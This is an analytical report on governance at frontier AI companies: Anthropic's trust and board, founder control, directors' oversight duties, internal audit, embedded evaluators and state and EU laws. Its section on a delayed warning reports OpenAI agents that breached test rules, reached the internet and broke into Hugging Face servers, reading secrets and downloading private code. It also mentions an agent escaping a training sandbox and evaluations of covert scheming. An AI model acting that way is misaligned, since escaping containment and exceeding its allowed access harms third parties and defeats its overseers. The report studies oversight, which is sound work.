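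The trust wins on paper, but the plan could fail at several points. According to Zinner, one of the four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three of the seven seats on its own, which is not a majority. The directors are also fiduciaries of the company, not delegates of the trustees, and could refuse to go along.

One empty seat is enough to end the trust's majority on the board, and in 2026 a seat stayed empty for months. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, records that Jay Kreps left one of the trust's seats in May and that the trustees had not filled it by October 7. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, under a charter that let the chief executive break most ties. The chief executive could not break ties on votes in which they had a conflict of interest, but a tied vote on a dismissal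 would presumably still have failed. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for about five months, though the trustees could have filled the seat at any time.

The founders could also seek support from employees, since the two groups together can now overrule the trust. The trust could therefore probably remove a chief executive who had lost the staff's confidence, but probably not a popular one. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and got Altman back by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's employees have a formal role in such a dispute.

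### How trustees get and keep their places

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. The sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, so with four in office three votes are enough. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. No investor or public official has a say in who becomes a trustee. The trustees must give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice of an appointment, and Anthropic said in an earlier announcement that they choose "in consultation with" the company. Notice and consultation give management a chance to object, though not a veto, before an appointment that is meant to be independent of it.

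The pool of candidates for these oversight roles is small. Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to its board in September 2026, was a member of Anthropic's trust in 2023, according to TheWrap.

Under the charter in force in October 2026, the company had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions. loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The trust could not forbid either one and could respond only through its directors, so the notice was useful only if it came early enough for the trustees to replace directors who disagreed with them. The attorneys general who receive advance notice from OpenAI are in a stronger position, because they can go to court.

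### What happens when the founders leave

The seven members of Founder LLC each have one vote for as long as they stay, so a departure increases the weight of those who remain. If two left, three of the other five would control the 50.1%. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often listed as a co-founder, is not a member.

According to Mowshowitz's (2026) *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, the trust in effect runs the company once enough founders have left. Public investors do not inherit the founders' control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will move to staggered terms after most of the founders leave. Directors on a staggered board come up for election in different years and are hard to remove early. An investor trying to take over Anthropic after the founders had left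 would therefore have to win elections over several years, and would still face the directors whom the trust elects.

This succession plan makes the quality of the trustees much more important once the founders leave. At present, a weak trust leaves power with founders who have a strong public commitment to safety. They have also pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which reduces their financial incentive to cut corners. After they leave, a weak trust would leave power with whichever executives were running the company.

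### Who can override the trust

The answer has changed since 2023, and many descriptions of the trust still give an old one.

- **2023:** A supermajority of stockholders could override the trust, and its designers planned for the required share to rise as the technology grew more powerful. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-compiled reference that calls for some caution, gives a threshold of 75% of voting power until November 2025 as one of two routes. The other ran through majorities of the founders' and preferred stock.
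- **Early October 2026:** The public charter had no override. It allowed the trust's Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with the trust's own consent and a supermajority of several share classes. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which was not public.
- **Since the November 2026 listing:** The founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, on Mowshowitz's reading of the October 26 prospectus. The founders' 50.1% is not enough by itself.

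The 2023 rule protected investors against trustees who might waste their money. The present rule instead lets the people who run and staff the company overrule trustees whose judgement they reject, and outside investors no longer appear able to overrule them without the founders. Employees may be a check on founders, since they know more than anyone else about what the company is building. But many also own stock and would lose money if the company held back a profitable model.

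### The controlled-company exemption and the safety committee

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to make up most of a listed company's board and to choose its nominees. It exempts controlled companies, in which a single holder has most of the power to elect directors. The exemption usually benefits a dominant founder or parent company. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects a majority of its board.

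The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, on the nominating committee, KSL reported. The trust's power is meant to keep management in check, but here it legally allows a manager to help pick directors. The practical effect is modest, because Class F would decide the three general seats anyway. Her place on the committee may matter more for the trust, because the committee also receives the trustees' notice of whom they plan to appoint.

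Anthropic's safety and risk committee belongs to the company's own board, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Anthropic's committee has only the authority that the board or the bylaws give it, and its members must weigh the stockholders' financial interests even on questions of safety.

The surest way to stop a release at Anthropic is therefore a vote of the full board. The trust elects four directors, enough to order management to hold a model back. That power is binding, and people outside management can exercise it by changing the directors, so it reaches the fourth step of the maturity scale. It does not reach the fifth, because there is no public record of the trustees using it against management's wishes. Choosing directors the company welcomes is weak evidence of what the trustees would do in a dispute.

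### Guardians who do too much

Some scholars of corporate law worry about trustees who choose their own successors and can act against investors. A paper summarised in EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* calls such people "self-appointed mission guardians". Critics usually complain that guardians do too little, because nobody rewards them for pursuing the mission, while founders, investors and employees with stock press them to put profit first. The paper accepts this, but adds that the same lack of accountability can lead guardians to do too much, which may harm both the investors and the mission. It calls this "double trouble".

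Its main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel.

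In response, customers organised counter-boycotts, an activist investor stepped in, and the directors and Unilever sued each other. Several American states sold pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the group lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors, who had wanted to end the sales, and gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025. Fried, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune that it was "an ill-considered arrangement" and that he had assumed no one would copy it.

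The paper's second example is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023. The dismissal nearly wiped out the investors and, according to the paper, may have made the company less safe because researchers who cared most about safety later left. The paper concludes that the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the danger. It describes Anthropic's design as better because a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and remove its directors, a "kill switch" that would discourage trustees from going too far.

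The harm to Unilever and the reversal in Israel are well documented. But the paper identifies only three companies with guardians of this kind, a tiny sample for judging guardians in general. Anthropic, one of the three, has had no such crisis, and Ben & Jerry's went two decades without a public one. The claim that OpenAI became less safe is plausible but impossible to check, since nobody can observe what the company would have done under the old board.

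In both cases, the guardians had enough power to start a fight but not enough to win it, a problem the kill switch would not fix. Unilever bypassed the Ben & Jerry's directors within about a year, and OpenAI's directors gave in after five days. The guardians' power hurt investors, but the mission suffered because they had too little power to make their decisions last. Making guardians easier to dismiss protects investors, but it helps the mission only by discouraging guardians from starting fights they would lose.

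Anthropic has since changed the feature that the paper praised. Fortune covered the paper in June 2026, months before the listing, when investors' votes still counted toward the switch. The founders and employees now hold the switch, so public investors cannot remove trustees who damage their interests. The trustees still have a reason to be cautious, because the staff could revolt, but that threat is closer to what defeated OpenAI's board than to anything Unilever's stockholders did.

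### A trust that does too little

Other critics think Anthropic's trustees are too weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was posted on LessWrong when the trust still elected one of five directors. It raised the possibility that stockholders could overrule or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published. One commenter argued that investors such as Google and Amazon must have more power than the trust or the employees, because otherwise they would not have invested.

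The listing has settled that suspicion. Amazon and Google hold stock with no general vote, and the trust elects a majority of the board. The two companies may have influence through their contracts to supply Anthropic with computing capacity, but not through their shares. The post was right, however, that the trust could be overridden. It still can be, but by different parties.

The complaint about secrecy was stronger. According to loops, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public as late as October 7, 2026, and the trust had no obligation to file anything publicly. Outsiders could not rule out that the voting agreement bound the trust to elect particular directors. This secrecy did not prove that the trust was weak, but it prevented anyone from showing that it was strong. The prospectus filed that month improved matters a good deal by setting out the trust's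 seats, terms and rules of appointment. Securities law requires disclosure to investors, and the public learned the terms as a by-product.

Mowshowitz has a different objection, to the people the trust chooses. He thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The backgrounds of the three directors in the trust's seats in October support this view: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who has run the drug company Novartis. All three know how to oversee a large company, and Narasimhan comes from an industry in which regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. None of them made a career in AI research, so they have to rely on the company's staff, or on outsiders it lets in, to tell them how dangerous a new model is.

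## Ordinary boards: founder control, the duty of oversight and internal audit

Directors of every AI company, including Anthropic, depend on staff to tell them how dangerous a model is. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have no trust or foundation that can replace directors who fail to ask about the danger. Like other listed companies, they rely on stockholders' votes, the directors' legal duty to oversee the company, and an internal system for passing bad news upward.

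### Who holds the votes

Microsoft, which trains its own models and owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the only one of the four companies whose outside stockholders could replace the board. Each Microsoft share has one vote, and the largest holders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock. The other three companies gave their founders shares with ten votes each. The table shows the position in 2025 for Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and after the June 2026 listing for SpaceX.

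| Company | Who can decide a stockholder vote | Board committee closest to AI risk | What outside stockholders can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No single holder | Environmental, social and public policy committee, whose remit includes responsible AI | New directors, if a majority agrees |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, with just over half the votes | Audit and compliance committee, as part of general risk | Nothing by vote if both founders object, but they can sue |
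| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg alone, with about 61% | Audit and risk oversight committee, as part of general risk | Nothing by vote if Zuckerberg objects, but they can sue |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk alone, with about 82% | Securities rules require only an independent audit committee | Nothing by vote if Musk objects, and some claims must go to arbitration |

Stockholders can also propose resolutions, but most are only advisory. In 2024 Alphabet's board opposed a proposal to add AI oversight to the audit and compliance committee's charter, and the proposal failed. At Meta, a resolution would lose by 61% to 39% even if every outside stockholder supported it.

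### SpaceX and the end of xAI's benefit status

Musk has more formal power than any other head of a frontier AI company. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the board on their own and vote with the other stockholders on the remaining seats. Fortune (2026) put Musk's share of all votes after the offering at roughly 82.4%.

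Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive or chair, so the directors cannot dismiss him. Fortune reported that overseers of several large funds objected in a letter that he could lose his job only by voting against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the provision "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's directors used that power to dismiss Altman in 2023, although the dismissal did not last.

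The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, complained in a letter that the Class B rights would continue indefinitely unless the holder transferred the shares (CII (2026)). *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) adds that if Musk died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to heirs or trust managers whom the prospectus does not name.

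Like Anthropic, SpaceX is a controlled company. It intends to use the exemptions this allows, including one from the requirement for a fully independent pay committee. Federal securities rules still require an independent audit committee, so that committee is the most dependable place at SpaceX to assign oversight of AI risk, although Musk has the votes to choose its members too.

xAI once had a public purpose in its legal form. It registered in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a for-profit form similar to Delaware's PBC, but it had dropped the status by May 2024. The change attracted little notice until the press reported it in August 2025. Since the merger with SpaceX, xAI has been a business inside a Texas corporation, without the benefit status it started with.

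Outside investors can still complain, but they must usually go to court to compel an answer. SOC Investment Group, for example, objected that SpaceX's filing left out a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

### The duty of oversight

The main claim they can bring comes from *In re Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Caremark was a health-care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of making illegal payments to doctors who referred patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting serious problems to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in 2006.

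A plaintiff must prove either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Bad faith breaches the duty of loyalty, so a charter clause that excuses carelessness does not protect the directors. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that executives owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

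Most oversight claims fail before trial. Allen called this possibly "the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. The stockholder sues on the company's behalf, and so must first show that at least half the board could not judge the claim fairly. The complaint must also set out specific facts before the plaintiff can question witnesses or demand emails. Those facts usually come from board minutes, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that stockholders can inspect. Showing that the company's reporting system was poor does not prove that it had none, and a disaster does not prove that anyone acted in bad faith.

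*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made oversight claims easier to bring when the risk is central to the business. In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to the ice-cream maker Blue Bell killed three people. Inspectors had reported problems to its managers for years, but according to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, managers were not required to report on it, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the board itself needed some way to hear about it.

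Directors cannot credibly claim good faith if they have no means of learning about the risk most likely to ruin the company. After two fatal crashes, the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning in 2021 to the Boeing board's oversight of aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Meta's directors settled an oversight case about users' privacy in 2025, reportedly for $190 million. The money in these cases goes to the company, not to the people it harmed.

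A model that escapes its developer's control looks like a mission-critical risk for a frontier AI company, so a board that never discussed the subject would resemble Blue Bell's. But courts rarely hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk, a limit that matters for AI. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to reach its customers, although the responsible committees had not reported to the board on cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge stressed that the directors had not allowed the company to break the law.

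California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, probably narrows that gap. It requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a safety lapse can also be a breach of law. A board can still satisfy its duty of oversight with a committee that meets, receives reports and keeps minutes, even if the directors then make poor decisions.

### Companies outside Delaware

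Directors' duties depend on the state where a company is incorporated, regardless of where it does business. Delaware law governs Alphabet's directors. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, where courts often look to Delaware decisions but are not bound by them.

SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which gives directors more protection. Under a 2025 statute, a stockholder who sues the directors of a listed company must generally prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A director who deliberately ignored warnings might still be liable, but Texas courts have decided little on the point. The statute also lets a company set a minimum shareholding for anyone suing on its behalf. The minimum can be as high as 3% of the company's stock, or $30 billion at a company worth $1 trillion.

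SpaceX's terms add another obstacle. According to Wang, they send some stockholder disputes to arbitration and restrict where others can be filed. Arbitrators usually work in private and create no precedent. The duty may formally apply at SpaceX, but its stockholders have a much weaker way to enforce it than Alphabet's do.

### How bad news is meant to reach the board

Directors meet only a few times a year, so they need people inside the company to find problems for them. Large companies usually divide this work among three groups. In a test of whether a model can hack into computers, for example, the research team running the test is responsible for the risk. It decides whether the model is properly contained, monitors the test and stops it if something goes wrong. A separate security, risk or compliance function sets the rules, challenges the team's judgement and takes disagreements to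 senior managers. Internal audit checks whether both groups did their jobs, and reports to the board instead of to the executives whose work it examines.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does much of the challenging before a release, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive or someone acting in his place decides, subject to intervention by the Safety and Security Committee (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds continuing legal and compliance reviews and an assessment at least once a year. Because the company's legal function also oversees changes to the framework, these checks are closer to the challenge function than to an independent audit.

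The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and Anthropic are all listed, does not. Large companies normally have internal auditors anyway, mainly to check financial controls, but internal audits of AI safety are less common.

### Designing an internal audit of AI safety

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal for internal audit. It found little evidence that outside checks of AI companies covered how each company was run, beyond particular models and security certificates. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many of these companies have signed, already expects someone to give the board assurance about how the company is run. The paper's ratings of the options are judgements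 that draw on banking, computer security and audit standards, not measurements from AI companies.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the people who make decisions. Auditing the model, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour, gives the most direct evidence, but it costs the most, delays releases and goes out of date quickly. An audit of access controls, monitoring and incident response stays valid longer and uses skills that ordinary technology auditors already have, but it does not show how dangerous the model is. Examining who can approve, escalate or override a decision is cheapest, but good procedures can hide bad practice. The credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers before its 2017 breach and still left known security flaws unrepaired. The paper rates a combination of all three best overall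 for lasting assurance, though it is expensive.

A company can staff internal audit with its own employees or hire an outside firm. Employees know the company best and can keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Employees who recently worked on safety also need a cooling-off period before they become auditors, because they might otherwise check controls they helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it must receive sensitive information and may want to sell the company other services. Monzo, a British bank, started with a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

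The paper argues for a permanent chief audit executive who can bring in specialists. It cites the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models and reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence directly. This protects the company's secrets, but the reviewer has to trust the company's answers.

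An auditor's access may be limited to policies and organisation charts, or it may extend to internal reports, staff interviews and incident records, or even to logs and code. More access gives better assurance but creates more ways for information to leak. Companies can reduce this risk by giving auditors different levels of clearance, letting them read material only in a secure room or ending their access after a set time.

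Internal auditors normally audit high-risk areas once a year, which is infrequent for companies whose models change every few months. Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing the riskiest areas more often and doing rapid six-to-eight-week reviews when something unexpected happens. However, more audits take staff away from safety work.

The audit chief proposes a plan, the board approves it, and the findings go straight to the directors. Auditors also need to be separate from the product and safety teams, with pay that does not depend on releasing models. The weak point at a founder-controlled company is that internal audit can inform the board of problems but cannot make it independent. At SpaceX, for example, an audit chief who criticised Musk's decisions would report to directors who hold their seats through Musk's votes.

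### The cost of a delayed warning

OpenAI's 2026 incident is the clearest example of a warning that reached the wrong people. The models were agents, which can take actions on computers without a person directing each step. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents in testing communicating with each other and reaching the internet, both of which the test rules forbade. A month later, staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert.

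When the agents crashed a server in early July, the people leading the response did not know how significant the agents' communications were, and testing resumed. The agents then broke into Hugging Face between July 10 and July 12. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection through an incident investigation triggered by a new alert, not through an audit.

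Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, date the early sighting to around May 26. It therefore took about 55 days for what some employees knew to reach people who understood it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

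OpenAI calculated afterwards that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The employees' observation in May was a much earlier warning, about six weeks before the breach, but the company had no reliable way to pass it on.

Part of the problem was how OpenAI classified such behaviour. After agents posted on outside websites that spring, the company said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, "largely as a research question", SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI put such findings in research publications, whereas it would have sent a security finding to people with the power to shut something down.

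An internal audit of incident response might have found the missing connection beforehand. Once the trouble started, an audit would have been slow to help, since a rapid review begun on May 26 would have finished between July 7 and July 21, and the break-in started on July 10. Audit is most useful for checking in advance that warnings get passed on. The team running a test also needs the authority to stop it immediately.

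OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September another agent reached the internet during training. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it was expected to, and nobody stopped it by hand for more than two hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI found and published the failure, which counts in its favour, but the new procedure was plainly not yet routine.

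### Employees who raise concerns

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the July attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly for the models to come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which draws on messages seen by The New York Times. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took all such concerns seriously. The employees' account is anonymous, but OpenAI later acknowledged the weakness it describes.

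OpenAI already had a formal channel for staff concerns. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, offers an anonymous reporting line, forbids retaliation and lets staff contact regulators without telling the company first. A report about AI safety goes to the Compliance team, which consults experts and may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. Compliance may also conclude that the right people are already making the decision and take the report no further.

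That last option is reasonable, since colleagues often disagree about safety in good faith. But it also means that a team inside the company decides whether a concern reaches the committee that can halt a release. For misconduct reports, the policy says the company aims to acknowledge them within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The main text sets no such deadlines for safety concerns and states that their review is not a formal investigation.

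In September 2026 OpenAI added a procedure for incidents in which its models misbehave. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases can take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees can appeal to senior leadership against a decision not to publish a case. The procedure is voluntary, and appeals go to the same level of the company that reportedly dismissed the earlier warnings.

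California's frontier AI act provides firmer protection. It forbids the largest developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger, and lets those employees sue, but it covers only those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on general whistleblower laws. The companies must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. Directors who read such a report and do nothing will find it much harder to argue that they did not know of the danger.

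## Outside checks: evaluators, regulators, attorneys general and courts

Employees who report a danger depend on managers or directors to act on it. Outsiders are freer to speak but usually know much less. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI and can see a good deal, but they cannot order either company to act. Regulators and judges can, though usually after the event and with less information.

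### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access to a company's staff, systems or documents. For years, AI companies have invited outsiders to test particular models, but a short visit is a poor way to understand a company. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two staff members from the nonprofit METR and a researcher from another group went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered "significantly worse" than a human researcher's.

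In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without letting them work in its offices.

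### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic opened its systems to METR in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

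Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute those in public without revealing what they cover. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, does narrow investigations and needs permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without permission, subject to redactions. Reuters had reported days before the announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have conceded some of that control.

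METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It accepts free access to the companies' models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Free access makes METR mildly dependent on the companies, because losing it would hinder METR's work.

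Anthropic's comparison of the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks is too generous, because METR has access by Anthropic's consent. Bank examiners enter under a statute, the bank does not choose them, and their agency can order the bank to change its conduct.

METR has already shown that it will contradict Anthropic in public. On November 5 it published two reports from an earlier project. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that project was separate from the embedded team. METR had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. This matters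 for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to prepare for each one.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it judged that the company's public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic priced its shares 13 days later. The reports came out despite the bad timing for the company, which had invited METR.

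According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a strong one, since publishing ways to accelerate AI development would worsen the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic decides which details that reason covers, and readers have to take METR's word for the evidence they cannot see.

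### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors cover narrower subjects than METR does at Anthropic, and each works under different terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and pre-approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
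| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, test records and monitoring records for that run | Its own findings, with redactions of confidential material |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models and the reasoning they write before answering | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
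| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined further | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's role differs from that of the other evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't much of a check on the company. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and workspace.

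Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and decides every request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The announcement also states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's, which fairly directly contradicts Altman's September promise.

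The limits on talking to staff are probably the most serious. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

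Employees gave the earliest warnings before the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who had read only test records and talked only to approved staff would have had little chance of hearing them.

In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles for assessors that the company set out in September, which also include time for it to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers commonly allow software makers such a delay, which is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit but less so for a finding about how the company behaved.

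Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. That is fair, but it would be too strong to say the same of their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential, and Apollo has announced that OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz seems about right that the partners are credible and that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but that the programme falls well short of what Altman promised.

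No evaluator at either company can stop or delay a release. METR would have to publish its concerns and hope that Anthropic's trustees or directors, or a regulator, acted on them. Transluce has the most direct route to a body that can halt a launch, because its complete, unredacted findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take disputes over access directly to the committee. The pilot began in early December 2026, so the committee will not see the results until 2027.

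METR's work at Anthropic reaches the third step of the maturity scale because an outsider examines the company's risk management and reports on it. OpenAI's agreements are at the second step because they are binding, and will reach the third when the assessors publish. These programmes cover alignment, monitoring and training. They do not address the concerns of a town that shares its water with a data centre, or of a person whose voice a product has copied.

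### Three laws for frontier developers

Companies must comply with statutes, whereas they can decline to renew an evaluator's access. Three laws deal directly with the most capable models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first such law in the United States. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to more closely match California's. The European Union's AI Act covers many uses of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

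| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large developers, on nearly the same thresholds | All providers of such models in the EU, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same, plus a filing with a new state office | A summary of the training content |
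| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

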